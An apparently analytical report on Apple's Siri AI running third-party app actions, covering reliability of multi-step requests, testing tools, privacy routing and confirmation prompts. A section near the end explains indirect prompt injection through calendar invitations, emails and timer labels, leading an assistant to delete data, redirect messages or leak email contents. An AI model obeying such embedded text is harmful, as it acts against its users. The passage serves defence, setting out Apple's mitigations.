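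Siri AI can sometimes recover from a failed step, mostly by asking the user. An intent reports whether it succeeded, the planner can receive a follow-up question, and a developer can specify in the skill what to do if, for example, a restaurant is closed. Recovery beyond that is doubtful. In July, Viticci often got a general error message with no explanation, and a question that failed by voice sometimes worked when typed a few seconds later. After Siri AI cut short a list of overdue reminders, it apologised and then made the same mistake again. Apple may have fixed these faults since, but a planner that repeats a failed step unchanged would do more damage in a longer chain of steps.

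A request can also fail partway through. Suppose the delivery app has one action for adding a dish to the basket and another for paying, and the payment fails. The dishes are still in the basket, so if Siri AI starts again from the beginning, the customer may end up with two portions of everything. The developer can avoid this by writing one intent that submits the whole order, or by instructing Siri AI in the skill to check the basket first.

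A chain could also run into the daily usage limit. MacStories quotes an Apple support page saying that Siri AI pauses "advanced requests" once a user reaches the limit, while everyday ones continue to work. Texting Mark the address of a party counts as an everyday request, but also telling him when to leave home makes it an advanced one. So the multi-step requests that skills are for will stop first, and a developer can't fix that from within the app.

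The firmest limit on Siri AI is still that it needs a declared action. Mayo found that when no suitable action exists, Siri AI says it can't do the task and often explains the steps so the user can do them by hand. Claude and Codex on a Mac, by contrast, will move the pointer and type commands until they finish the job.

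## How reliably assistants choose and combine app actions

An action that an app declares helps a customer only if Siri AI picks it at the right moment and fills in its details correctly. Most of the evidence on how often that happens comes from reviewers who used Siri AI in daily life around the September release. Their trials were small and informal, and most of the tasks involved Apple's own apps. All the trials predate the 27.3 betas, so they don't cover custom actions or skills.

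### What reviewers tried

In the largest trial, technology writer David Pogue put 125 requests to the finished version of Siri AI in its first week. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, agrees with Pogue that the software works and describes the results as some surprising successes and a few failures, but gives no tally. Snell thinks the failures show that Apple most needs to connect Siri AI to more apps, including Health.

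In *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, Pogue (2026) lists what he asked the assistant during a trip to a festival in Austin, Texas. From dinner on Wednesday to dinner on Thursday he made 14 requests, and 12 worked. While his hands were full, Siri AI told him when his flight left. It also found his hotel loyalty number at the check-in desk and identified a barbecue restaurant from photos he had taken on an earlier visit. It failed to find a photo of him with Tim Cook, though it found photos of him at Apple Park. When he asked for the closest food of any kind, it sent him to a vending machine inside a locked federal building.

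Eleven of those 14 requests were for information or something he had stored. The other three changed something: Siri AI split a restaurant bill, corrected a word he had dictated, and sent his wife a photo when he said "Send this to Nicki". The photo request is closest to what custom actions will require, because Siri AI had to work out what "this" was and who Nicki was before it could act. The photo was on the screen and Nicki is a contact he writes to often, so this was about as easy as such a request gets.

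In *iOS 27 Review*, Moren (2026) describes asking Siri AI, while driving, for an old episode about the American Revolution from a history podcast Moren didn't subscribe to. Siri AI reported that it had found one match, and played it when told to. It also added a flight to the calendar from a web page. Another time, Moren asked how far away a visible skyscraper was, then realised that Siri AI had answered by plotting directions to it, and had to follow up. Moren warns that Siri AI, like any chatbot built on a language model, can misunderstand requests and invent answers.

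*Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026) is probably the most useful record for app makers because it includes the same request made many times to a non-Apple app. Podfeet, a podcaster, often asked Siri AI during walks to send someone a message through Telegram. Siri AI usually did, but lately it had sometimes replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't send a Telegram." Reminders were similarly erratic. Siri AI usually created them, but it occasionally required podfeet to unlock the iPhone first, with no pattern that podfeet could find.

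Sending a message is one of the actions Apple wrote a schema for, so it ought to be among the most reliable. Podfeet wonders, half joking, whether Siri AI thinks the request is for a Western Union telegram. If so, other apps named after ordinary words are likely to have the same problem. Whatever the cause, an intermittent fault is more annoying than its average rate suggests. If a request works nine times in ten, someone who makes it every day has a 52% chance of at least one failure in a week.

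Users commonly complain that Siri AI is slow. Podfeet's garage door used to start opening within a few seconds, but Siri AI now takes five to ten seconds just to pass on the command. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, calls the software "*really* capable" but waits several seconds for it to pause whatever is playing. If each of the six steps in the Friday dinner order took five seconds, the whole order would take half a minute, although some of the delay may occur only once per request.

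A half-minute wait might still be acceptable for ordering food. In June, *I spent a week with Siri AI* (Velasco, 2026) reported that the first beta could not place a DoorDash order. Google's Gemini placed one but took more than two minutes.

In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) is harsher about the underlying models, calling them "subpar compared to the competition" for anything beyond a simple question, but thinks Siri AI makes up for this with its access to personal data and apps. That access may help less with custom actions. To find a flight time, the model mostly needs access to the right email, but it needs more judgement to choose among as many as 40 tools in an app Apple has never seen.

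None of these results gives a reliable success rate. Twelve out of 14 is 86%, but with so few requests the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 96%, even if Pogue had picked them at random. Instead, he chose a hectic day to show readers the software's potential.

There is even less evidence about the reliability of the 27.3 betas. AI Strides noted on 4 November that its source reports contained no independent measurements of reliability. The reactions Tsai collected a week later include praise, a complaint from Europe and details from the beta's code, but no test results.

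### The arithmetic of several steps

A multi-step request is more likely to fail than any single step in it. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, a four-step request succeeds about 81% of the time and an eight-step request about 66%.

| Success rate of each step | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps | 32 steps |
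|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 53% | 43% | 3% |
| 95% | 81% | 74% | 66% | 19% |
| 99% | 96% | 94% | 92% | 72% |

Sending the sneakers takes four steps, and the Friday dinner takes about six. A skill can have at most 32 steps. The percentages in the first column are illustrative because nobody outside Apple knows the real figures.

If each of the six steps succeeded 95% of the time, about one Friday dinner order in four would go wrong. To get nine orders in ten right, each step would have to succeed 98.3% of the time. A delivery company can't improve Apple's model, but it can reduce the number of steps. Three of the six steps check one dish each. Replacing them with a single action that checks the whole order would leave four steps and raise the expected success rate from 74% to 81%.

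Failures are probably not independent, so the table probably understates how often long requests succeed. Some requests are easy at every step, while others are hard at every step, for example because the customer mumbles or has two similar orders on file. Suppose half of all requests never fail and the other half succeed 90% of the time at each step. The average is still 95% per step, but eight-step requests now succeed about 72% of the time instead of 66%, and 32-step requests about 52% instead of 19%. However, the failures fall repeatedly on the same customers, so some people would find Siri AI dependable while others would give up on it.

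### Checking results and asking the customer

The table's figures also apply only if nobody notices a failed step. Siri AI may notice the failure and try again. If it notices four out of five failures and its second attempt is as likely to succeed as its first, the success rate for a single step rises from 95% to 98.8%, and the rate for the eight-step chain rises from 66% to 91%.

That is a large gain from one retry, but the assistant has to notice a failure before it can retry, and the easiest failures to notice do the least harm. A closed restaurant produces an error, but the wrong past order doesn't, and neither did the ex-partner's entry in Contacts. In the example, one step in a hundred would still go wrong without anyone knowing, which over eight steps would affect nearly one request in twelve.

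Retrying is also unsafe for some actions. If the connection drops just after the app submits a dinner order, Siri AI may not receive confirmation that the order went through, and a second attempt could place a duplicate order. The app's developer can prevent this by giving each order a unique number and refusing to process the same number twice.

Users can catch errors that the software can't. In a July test, Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* asked for the latest transaction in Messages and got an earlier payment. When told it wasn't the most recent, Siri AI looked again and found the right one. Pogue got his photos by rephrasing his request. Both reviewers could see that the first answer was wrong, which is harder for someone listening through AirPods on a walk.

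The point at which Siri AI asks for confirmation affects how many mistakes it catches. In the Friday dinner skill, Siri AI states the total and the address just before placing the order, after five other steps. If each step is right 95% of the time, about 23 of every 100 orders would contain a mistake by then. If customers notice nine in ten of those mistakes, only about two wrong orders reach the restaurant. The other 20 or so customers don't get dinner automatically, but they can correct the order before they are charged.

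Asking the customer to confirm after every step would catch more mistakes, but answering six questions would take longer than opening the app. People also stop reading confirmations that are nearly always right, so the nine-in-ten figure is probably too high for a customer placing her thirtieth weekly order. A search or a draft needs no confirmation, but for an order the best compromise seems to be one question before the step that can't be undone, listing the dishes, price and address.

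### What Apple's testing framework checks

Developers don't have to wait for reviewers. With the version 27 systems, Apple introduced AppIntentsTesting, a framework that runs an app's declared actions automatically and checks the results. Sriram (2026), in *Validate your App Intents adoption with AppIntentsTesting*, demonstrates it on CometCal, a sample calendar app. For the delivery app's change of address, the core of a test might look roughly like this:

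```swift
let app = IntentDefinitions(bundleIdentifier: "com.example.delivery")

let change = app.intents["ChangeAddressIntent"].makeIntent(
    order: "noodles",
    newAddress: "12 Mill Lane"
)
try await change.run()
```

The test runs in a separate process from the app and doesn't access its internal code. It has the system carry out the intent on the device, through the same path that Siri and the Shortcuts app use. A developer can run these tests after every change to the app.

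Sriram's examples cover four kinds of fault. A test can check that an action does its job, such as creating a calendar with the right title. It can search for an entity by name, which failed at first in the demonstration because nobody had written the search. It can query Spotlight to confirm that a new event is in the index. In CometCal, someone had switched off the indexing code during development and forgotten to turn it back on, and nobody noticed until a search returned nothing, because the app itself behaved normally. A test can also check which entity the system identifies as being on screen. CometCal had supplied the calendar's identifier instead of the event's, so Siri could not have identified "this event".

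Faults like these would make a request fail, however capable the model was. Sriram also chains two actions, creating an event and then passing it to a second action that renames it, so a developer can check that the steps of the Friday dinner request work together.

The test in the example code names the intent and supplies the inputs, both of which Siri AI has to work out from a request such as "tell them I'm at Mill Lane". The test doesn't use a language model. The system looks up orders that match "noodles" and takes the first. If two noodle orders were on the way, the test would change one of them and pass, even though Siri AI should ask which one the customer meant.

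Passing tests in Apple's AppIntentsTesting means the system can reach an intent, but it doesn't show that Siri AI will find the intent from a person's own words, because the tests contain no such words. Apple's engineers have been a little loose about this distinction. When Ravi asked on Apple's developer forum, in *Sirikit to AppIntent Migration*, how to confirm that Siri AI can discover an intent through natural language, an Apple engineer recommended AppIntentsTesting and said that passing tests "mean the system can actually reach your intent". Sriram gives better advice, which is to try the actions by hand with Siri once the tests pass.

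Manual testing also has gaps. In *model variants with Siri AI as it relates to App Intents*, another developer asked whether results would differ on the iPhone Air and iPhone 17 Pro, which have Apple's best on-device models. The engineer replied that the framework, together with trying Siri on any device that supports Apple Intelligence, should ensure that an app works well.

Developers in the European Union can't test their integrations by talking to Siri AI on an iPhone. Noel133708, in *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, asked for an approved way to test how Siri finds an action, fills in its inputs and handles errors. Apple replied with a link to its page for interoperability requests. A developer in Berlin could do some of this testing on a Mac, but would have to sell an iPhone integration to Americans without first trying it by voice on an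 iPhone.

### Testing whether Siri AI picks the right action

The preview includes Siri Evaluations, a tool for the part that AppIntentsTesting skips. A developer writes a set of requests and measures how Siri AI responds, according to AI Strides, which again relies on Unite.AI. Gubarenko reports that Apple's engineers recommended the tool in the November question session for testing whether the number of tools, their descriptions and the form of their inputs lead to reliable choices. They told developers to expect several rounds of changes. A companion tool in Xcode, the Siri Integration Advisor, gives feedback on the code.

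A delivery company could test Siri AI with 50 differently worded requests to change the delivery address for an order. If Siri AI kept choosing the action that edits the customer's saved home address, the company could rename one of the two actions and run the same requests again.

If 60 varied test requests all succeed, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1%, roughly what long chains need, takes about 300 requests without a failure. Running one request many times is also worthwhile, given podfeet's experience with Telegram.

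Apple also has a general framework with a similar name, Evaluations, described in *Meet the Evaluations framework* (2026). It is for AI features that developers build into their own apps, so a good score there is little evidence of how well Siri AI will work. Some of its reasoning still applies. The developer guide *Evaluations* explains that a model may give a different answer on every run without any of them being wrong, so a developer has to measure whether the output is good enough, often enough. For features that call tools, *Foundation Models Evaluations Reference* lists separate checks for the tools called, their order and their inputs. It also helps to keep these apart when testing the Friday dinner, because the problems have different fixes. If the assistant chooses the wrong tool, the tool usually needs a better description. If it gets the steps in the wrong order, the skill needs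 to be clearer. A wrong input may mean that two fields have similar names.

A developer's own test set can't contain requests nobody on the team thought of. Staff at a delivery company know that the app's term is "redirect", but a customer might say "I'm not home, send it to my sister's". Staff phones also have less on them than customers' phones, which may hold three food apps and years of old orders. Until spring, developers could take real wording from their customer service records. Because Siri's behaviour may change before release, a test score from November may no longer be accurate in April.

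Apple is in a much better position to measure all this, but it does not appear to have published any success rate for Siri AI. Developers would benefit most from knowing how often Siri AI picks the right tool when an app offers 5, 20 or 40 of them. The next most useful figures would be the completion rate for chains of different lengths and a comparison between schemas and custom actions, since Apple's engineers recommend schemas as the safer choice without saying how much safer they are. For customers, the important number is how often Siri AI does the wrong thing instead of declining or asking. Podfeet lost a few seconds when Siri AI refused to send a Telegram message, but sending it to the wrong person would have been worse.

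## Where personal data goes and who approves an action

A customer who says "Change the address to 12 Mill Lane, and tell the courier the bell is broken" reveals where she will be this evening. The food order she is changing contains her home address and what she eats. Her phone handles all of this data, and a server Apple controls handles some of it. The delivery company gets what it needs to deliver the order, but Apple's privacy promises don't extend to that company.

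### One request, step by step

Siri AI begins by searching the phone's Spotlight semantic index and its App Toolbox, Apple's name for the collection of actions that apps have declared. Apple said in June that both work entirely on the device, so the phone can find tonight's order among hundreds of old ones without uploading the rest.

To choose a custom action, Siri AI sends a request to Private Cloud Compute. According to Gubarenko, Apple's engineers said the request includes information about the app's tools and their parameters. For the delivery app, that means at least the descriptions of its actions and the inputs they take. The request must also include the customer's words, since the model has to interpret them. How much of the order is sent matters more, because the full record would include her home address, while a title such as "Noodles, Tuesday" might be enough to identify the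 order.

The action itself runs on her phone, and the app contacts the delivery company as it would if she had typed the new address herself.

| Place | What it handles | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Her phone | The index, the screen and the list of app actions | The index and the app's own data |
| Private Cloud Compute | Her request, the tool descriptions and the inputs | Nothing, according to Apple |
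| iCloud | Her conversations with Siri AI, for use on her other devices | The conversation history |
| The delivery company | The order's identifier, the new address and the note | Whatever its own privacy policy allows |

Even if the server discards her request within seconds, iCloud has a copy of the conversation, and the Siri app on her iPad can still show it to anyone who shares that iPad.

### How outsiders can check the servers

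Apple set five requirements for Private Cloud Compute when it introduced it in 2024, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the same five for 2026. "Stateless computation" means a server uses personal data only to answer the request and then discards it. "Enforceable guarantees" means the technology imposes the limits, so users don't have to rely on company policy. "No privileged runtime access" means even Apple's staff have no special access to a running server. "Non-targetability" means an attacker can't single out one person's requests without attacking the system broadly. "Verifiable transparency" means outside researchers can check these promises against the software the servers actually run.

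The check depends on attestation, in which the server proves cryptographically which software it is running before the phone sends a request. If Apple hasn't approved that software, the phone won't send it the request. Apple also publishes the approved programs, so to keep people's requests it would have to publish a program that did so, and researchers might find it. They can examine the programs with Apple's tools and test live servers in a research mode through its Security Bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws.

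This is much stronger evidence than a privacy policy, but checking it still takes expert work because Apple publishes compiled binaries, which are harder to understand than source code. Attestation also covers only the server's software, so it doesn't limit how much of the noodle order the phone sends.

### Google's part

Google helped build the models and provides some of the computers. Apple wrote in June that it had used the technologies behind Google's Gemini models to build its own Apple Foundation Models. NVIDIA, which supplies the chips, describes the models as "custom-built by Apple and Google". The newsletter *Big Apple Intelligence updates* notes that Apple does not run the Gemini model. Using a model that Google helped build doesn't in itself send Google any data.

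The computers matter more for privacy. Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres, but Apple has extended it to Google Cloud for "the most demanding tasks, including agentic tool-use and complex reasoning". Choosing among a delivery app's actions is tool use, so the Friday dinner request may well pass through a Google data centre. Apple's engineers said only that such requests go to Private Cloud Compute. Apple still runs its own servers alongside Google's, and InfoQ (2026) calls the change an expansion rather than a migration.

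Google therefore houses machines that process user data, but Apple designed the system so that Google can't read the data. Apple alone approves the software, and the machines use confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a program's memory from the computer's owner. Attackers have sometimes gotten around such shields, so Apple adds other protections. For components that could leak user data, attestation must rest on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor would not be enough. Apple also lists every Google machine in the system in a ledger that it can add to but can't quietly delete from.

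Google Cloud (2026) states that the platform meets Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency, but a supplier would be expected to say so. Apple was more informative in June, when it admitted that the Google servers would get the full set of protections gradually over the summer. Apple promised an updated security guide for later in the year. InfoQ adds that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions they use or how much capacity Apple has reserved. If the system works as Apple describes, Google receives no readable user data, but researchers have had only a few months to examine Google's servers, compared with Apple's own, which they have been able to examine since 2024.

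### Who decides what Siri AI may do

The developer decides first, by choosing which actions to declare. *What AppSec Teams Need to Know About App Intents* (2026), an analysis by the mobile security company NowSecure, points out that the app controls which actions it exposes but no longer controls when Siri AI selects them. If Siri AI can call a delivery app's payment action directly, showing the price on a screen before the Pay button doesn't protect the user.

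The user can allow or refuse access to an app. Lovejoy's *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* describes how this worked in a July beta. When Tesla owners asked about their car's remaining battery, Siri AI asked for permission to access Tessie, an independent app for Tesla cars, and then fetched the figure. It did the same kind of lookup with Ford's app, but not with Tesla's official one. These were requests to read data in an early beta, so the prompt for custom actions may differ.

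Giving Siri AI permission to use an app doesn't mean approving everything it later does there. In Apple Developer Forums' *Enhancement*, a developer argues that one-time permissions don't protect people from an assistant that mishears a request and picks a destructive action, or moves data between apps without authority. The developer asks Apple to add a check before every action. The check could allow the action, warn the user, refuse, or require confirmation, and it would leave a receipt on the device. A receipt would have helped the person whose sneakers went to an ex-partner, but only after they were sent.

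### When Siri AI asks for confirmation

Apple already has a narrower version of that check. *Secure your app*, an Apple session from the June conference, explains that the system evaluates the risk of an intent before running it. It considers fixed information about the action, such as whether it deletes something or sends data out, together with the current state of the system. If the risk is high, Siri AI asks the user for approval, and the intent does not run if the user declines.

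Apple's engineers said only that risky actions are "more likely to be confirmed", and they named no type of action for which the system always asks. TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a podcast episode, states that destructive actions always prompt for confirmation, which is a firmer promise than Apple's engineers made.

For custom actions, even the fixed risk information is uncertain. The engineers said that every intent has risk information, but the only source they described was the schema the intent adopts. For example, an app that adopts Apple's schema for deleting photos inherits the label "destructive". Placing a food order has no schema, and the session took place five months before Apple opened Siri AI to such actions. Until Apple explains how it rates custom actions, a developer should assume that the system might not ask the user to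 confirm them.

The developer can make the question certain by writing it into the action:

```swift
struct PlaceOrderIntent: AppIntent {
    static let title: LocalizedStringResource = "Place order"

    // This action does not run on a locked device.
    static let authenticationPolicy: IntentAuthenticationPolicy =
        .requiresAuthentication

    @Parameter(title: "Basket") var basket: BasketEntity

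    func perform() async throws -> some IntentResult & ProvidesDialog {
        // If the customer declines, the function stops here.
        try await requestConfirmation(
            actionName: .order,
            dialog: "\(basket.total), to \(basket.address). Order now?"
        )
        try await Deliveries.place(basket.id)
        return .result(dialog: "The restaurant has your order.")
    }
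}
```

The request for the user's approval should be in the action itself rather than in the app skill. According to Gubarenko, Apple's engineers said in November that a skill doesn't guarantee the order of the steps or stop Siri AI from calling a tool directly. They recommended putting two steps in a single action when one must always follow the other.

Apple's *App Intents updates* describes how developers can attach a condition so that an app asks for approval only in certain circumstances. They can also label content as shared or public, so that Siri AI prompts the user before a destructive or sensitive action on it. This would suit a family's shared shopping list. Another option is to make an action reversible, which may be better than asking in advance when a mistake is easy to correct. Some actions can't be reversed, such as a dinner order that the restaurant has already cooked.

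### What a locked phone allows

Confirmation is little use if the wrong person is answering. Siri AI works from the lock screen, so someone who picks up the customer's phone could try to redirect her dinner or ask where her last order went. App Intents lets the developer set one of three authentication levels, which the developer guide *App Intents Integration* lists by their names in code:

| Level | Effect |
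|---|---|
| `alwaysAllowed` | The action can run while the device is locked |
| `requiresAuthentication` | The user has to authenticate first, normally by unlocking the device |
| `requiresLocalDeviceAuthentication` | As the name implies, the user has to authenticate on the device that runs the action |

Apple sets a default level for each action built on a schema. The developer can make it stricter, but Xcode won't build an app that weakens it. Apple sets no level for custom actions, so the developer has to, and NowSecure warns that a configuration mistake could expose functions or information the developer never meant to offer.

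If changing the address requires an unlocked phone, the customer can't do it through her AirPods while the phone is in her bag. Tracking an order could reasonably stay available on the lock screen if the answer gives the arrival time but not the address.

A lock alone doesn't protect each person's data on a shared device. MacStories reports that HomeView, Apple's new smart-home display, makes messages and calendar entries available only when it recognises the user and that person's paired iPhone or iPad is nearby and recently unlocked.

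Apple has told developers little about what happens after approval. In the Apple Developer Forums thread *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, someone asked whether Apple supports an audit trail that would let an app show its user what Siri AI did and when. An Apple engineer suggested asking in another part of the forum. A careful delivery company would keep its own log of orders that came through Siri AI.

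### What the app learns, and what Siri AI learns

Much of Apple's privacy engineering protects the customer from Apple, but it protects her much less from the delivery company, which receives the new address and the note and can store both for years.

The app should not receive the rest of the conversation, such as anything she told Siri AI about a friend's divorce before she redirected the noodles, because the `perform` function needs only the inputs its developer declared. In *The standalone Siri app and cross-surface continuity* on the Apple Developer Forums, a developer asked Apple whether any other context reaches the app and where the privacy boundary lies. Apple ought to answer in writing before the spring.

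Declared inputs can still reveal a lot. Suppose the company added an optional text field called "Occasion" to its order action. Siri AI might fill it from the conversation with "birthday" or "after the funeral", and the company could use the answer for marketing. Apple could forbid this in its App Store terms. A simpler safeguard would be for Siri AI to leave optional fields empty unless the customer clearly meant the app to have the information. The customer could also read the values in a confirmation, if the developer chose to show them.

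When an app does its own searching instead of relying on the index, the company also learns what she looked for, even if she orders nothing. It would learn the same from the search box in its app.

Apps also pass data to Siri AI, which can use whatever the developer has published about an order and the text an action returns. Leaving the courier's phone number unpublished protects the courier, who can't control the customer's settings.

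### Hostile instructions in ordinary content

The main security problem is that a language model receives instructions and information both as text, so it may treat a sentence in an email as a command from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Apple's engineers illustrate it with Loose Leaf, an invented social network for tea drinkers whose assistant organises tea parties. The assistant reads the user's calendar to find a date. Anyone can send a calendar invitation, and a hostile one could contain text telling the assistant to delete the user's data.

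An attacker might change the details of an action the user wanted, such as redirecting a message meant for the user's mother to the attacker. Apple calls this data poisoning. The attacker might instead cause a different action, which Apple calls action poisoning. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the assistant sends the email's contents to a hostile website.

Even an action that looks harmless can help an attacker. Loose Leaf can set a timer for brewing tea, and the timer has a text label. If hostile text gets into the label, it can reach the model again when the user asks for a list of timers. For this reason, Apple's engineers said it would be unsafe to skip confirmation for timers entirely.

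Apple's engineers also cite Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which describes an assistant that can see private data, read untrusted text and communicate with the outside world. Siri AI can search private messages, including some from strangers, and can send messages. The engineers widened the last condition to include any action with side effects. By that measure, the November opening increases the risk, because Siri AI can now reach payments and bookings in any app that offers them. It can also find more text written by other people, such as restaurant reviews or shared notes, once apps add that text to the index.

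App skills raise a related problem, because Siri AI is supposed to follow them. A dishonest shop could write a skill that makes Siri AI steer customers towards its most expensive products or ask for more personal information than a purchase needs. Apple's App Store reviewers have a good chance of catching this, because a skill is short enough to read in a minute. They don't have that chance with a restaurant's menu, because the restaurant can change it every day.

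### Apple's defences

Apple recommends starting with defences that work the same way every time. An app can remove sensitive details before passing data to the model, so the model can't leak them. Confirmation and authentication also work this way, because ordinary code enforces them regardless of the model's input. Another defence, called spotlighting, puts markers around untrusted text to signal that the model should not follow instructions in it. Apple's engineers call spotlighting probabilistic, because an attacker may find wording that overcomes the markers.

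They said Apple had used some of these methods in Siri AI but did not say which. In a short answer in *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* on the Apple Developer Forums, Apple gave confirmations and device unlocking as two prominent examples.

The rules on context should also help. If the customer hasn't named the delivery app and nothing else points to it, a hostile email shouldn't be able to reach the app's order action. Apple's engineers presented these rules as a way to reduce ambiguity, so any security benefit may be incidental. The rules still leave a way in, because an app's tools become available when its content turns up in a search.

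A confirmation prompt helps users notice a changed recipient only if it identifies the recipient. Nearly everyone would approve "Send this message?", but most people would stop at "Send your hotel booking to a number that isn't in your contacts?"

Apple's engineers call indirect prompt injection an active research area and tell developers to reduce the risk rather than expect to remove it. In August, NowSecure advised companies to test complete workflows with malicious inputs. The advice is sound, though NowSecure sells security testing and so has a reason to emphasise the danger. Its analysis lists possible weaknesses but no measured attacks on Siri AI. The most useful missing figures are how often hostile text leads to a harmful action despite Apple's checks, and how much that rate changes when an app offers custom actions.

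### Apple's claim to be the most private

In June Apple called Siri "the world's most private digital assistant", without giving a measure or naming a rival. The claim is most convincing when applied to Apple's own access to people's requests. An ordinary cloud service can read the requests it processes, and its users rely on the company's policy and staff to protect them. Apple has tried to make itself unable to read requests, and it lets outsiders test whether it has succeeded. The on-device index also helps, because Siri can search someone's messages without first copying them all to a server.

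Users still have to rely on Apple's account of how much personal content accompanies a request for a custom action and which requests go to Google's data centres. Apple also has a commercial interest in its privacy claims, since it cites privacy and security to explain why Siri AI is missing from iPhones in the European Union. Privacy doesn't guarantee safety, though "most private" can sound like "safest". Even on a perfectly private server, Siri AI could select the wrong order or follow instructions in a hostile invitation.

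Apple's privacy rules limit capability less than they might seem to, and they are unlikely to be the main reason for the weakness that Viticci found in Apple's models. Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's machines so that it could run more demanding work under the same rules, and a better model could run there too.

Other drawbacks follow more directly from the design. If Apple can't read failed requests, it has a harder time learning why Siri AI wouldn't send podfeet's Telegram messages, and has to depend on testers and volunteers. A server that doesn't keep requests also can't hold the noodle order until five o'clock, so the phone would have to store that plan and start it.

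Apple is also holding back some features. Executive John Ternus said Apple wants Siri AI to offer agentic tools, but only once it can be sure that users understand the risks, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026). The article appeared on 3 November, the day Apple opened Siri AI to every app's actions.

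## Apple's leaders, their usage figure and their plans

John Ternus, who used to run hardware engineering, has been Apple's chief executive since 1 September 2026. He replaced Tim Cook, who announced his retirement in April after 15 years in the job, according to Fortune (2026). Ternus wants users to understand the risks before Siri AI gets agentic tools. Craig Federighi, the senior vice president of software engineering, has to build what Ternus asks for.

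### How AI came under Federighi

For years Federighi's division made Apple's operating systems, while John Giannandrea, whom Apple had hired from Google in 2018, ran Siri and AI research. In March 2025, as Apple was delaying the new Siri, Bloomberg reported that Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to deliver products. Cook gave Siri to Mike Rockwell, who had led the Vision Pro headset, and had him report to Federighi. That December Apple announced that Giannandrea would retire. Amar Subramanya, a researcher who had spent most of his career at Google, joined as vice president of AI to run Apple's models, AI research and safety evaluations. He also reported to Federighi.

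Rockwell's team builds the assistant, and Subramanya's team builds the models inside it. If Siri AI picks the wrong screenshot, either team could be at fault. Before 2025, only Cook had authority over both the people who built Siri and those who built the system around it. Federighi can now settle such problems himself.

Apple has already reversed one of Federighi's public positions. In a June 2025 interview with Tom's Guide, he said that Apple had never set out to release a chatbot and that people shouldn't have to open a separate chat to get something done. Seven months later, Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* (2026) welcomed a Bloomberg report that Apple was building a chatbot, and called the change a 180-degree turn. Siri AI now has its own app with saved conversations. The November design still partly addresses Federighi's objection,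 since a customer can redirect her dinner from the lock screen without opening a chat.

When Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, Federighi said that people should not have to hand the details of their lives to someone's AI cloud. On Apple's earnings call in November 2026, Ternus more bluntly promised protections "so no one can access users' data, not even Apple". Rijo (2026) notes in *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* that Ternus returned to privacy in three of his answers. Ternus's promise is too broad for custom actions, because a delivery company, for example, has to know the address it delivers to.

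### The reported push for 2027

On 9 November, six days after the Siri AI Developer Preview opened, the Apple news site Cult of Mac published Chawake (2026), *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast*. According to the article, Ternus is pressing engineers to speed up Apple's AI plans, and an agentic Siri could arrive as early as 2027. Cult of Mac seems to have been relaying another outlet's story, since the headline includes "reportedly". If the story is right, the pressure falls mainly on Federighi, because the engineers who build Siri and its models work for him.

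Apple's own statements are much vaguer. On the earnings call, Ternus described Siri AI as "primarily request-based today", meaning it acts when someone asks it to. He added that its "orchestrator-driven architecture" leaves room to expand what it can do over time. The orchestrator is the software that coordinates a request using the phone's index of content and its list of app actions. Ternus gave no date and named no new feature.

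*苹果财报会实录* (2026), an account of the call by the Chinese finance site 东方财富网, summarizes Apple's position as gradual improvement without giving an agent uncontrolled permissions. This is the site's paraphrase, but it fits what Ternus said about users and risk. He could still be pushing his engineers hard, because Apple can build a feature well before it is willing to release it, and it needs a working agent to study if it wants to explain the risks.

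The report is also hard to judge because "agentic Siri" could mean two things. It could mean an assistant that chooses and sequences several app actions on request. Apple is already testing one, and customers should get it after App Store submissions open in the spring, so the 2027 date would hardly be news. It could also mean an assistant that starts work unasked, or holds a dinner order until the restaurant opens at five. That would be a much bigger step, and Apple has announced nothing like it.

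Apple's record is a reason for caution about any date for the larger version. Apple previewed the personal Siri in June 2024 and released it to the public 27 months later, in September 2026, still as a beta. The November opening is some evidence that Apple can move faster, because it came seven months before developers expected it. A first demonstration at the June 2027 conference seems plausible. To finish the product by the end of that year, Apple would have to move faster than it did with the personal Siri, even though the problem is harder.

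Ternus has an obvious reason to hurry. Wheatley (2026), *Apple's stock drops as new CEO John Ternus delivers his first earnings*, published on the technology site SiliconANGLE, described Siri AI as stale on arrival because agents such as Dots and Muse could already carry out multi-step tasks. Wheatley wrote this the day before Apple opened Siri AI to every app's actions, so the comparison may have changed a little. The fall in Apple's share price that evening is weak evidence about Siri, because Wheatley links it to iPhone sales below expectations and a disappointing forecast.

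### What the 2.5 billion requests include

Apple's main evidence that people want an assistant from it is one figure, 2.5 billion requests a day. At the iPhone event on 9 September 2026, Lilian Rincon, Apple's vice president of product marketing for AI, said that "our users make over 2.5 billion requests every single day". Schwartz (2026), in *Apple Says Users Make 2.5 Billion Siri Requests Daily*, quotes the line from the video. Ternus repeated the figure on the earnings call in reply to Morgan Stanley analyst Erik Woodring. The call took place on 2 November, the date on the results that Apple (2026) published beforehand. Rijo takes Ternus's words from an Investing.com transcript.

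Rincon spoke five days before Siri AI's public release, so her figure almost entirely reflects use of the old Siri, with a small addition from people testing the summer betas. When Ternus repeated "more than 2.5 billion" in November, Siri AI had been out for seven weeks. His statement would have been true whether usage had risen, fallen slightly or stayed level since Rincon spoke.

The figure counts requests but doesn't measure how many succeeded, and Apple has not said how many people made them. Each time podfeet asked Siri AI to send a Telegram message and it refused, the attempt presumably counted as a request. A commenter on MacTechNews, a German Apple site, similarly complained that someone who has to call Siri three times to get one correct result has made two calls too many. Because people repeat failed requests, a less reliable assistant could have a higher usage figure than a better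 one.

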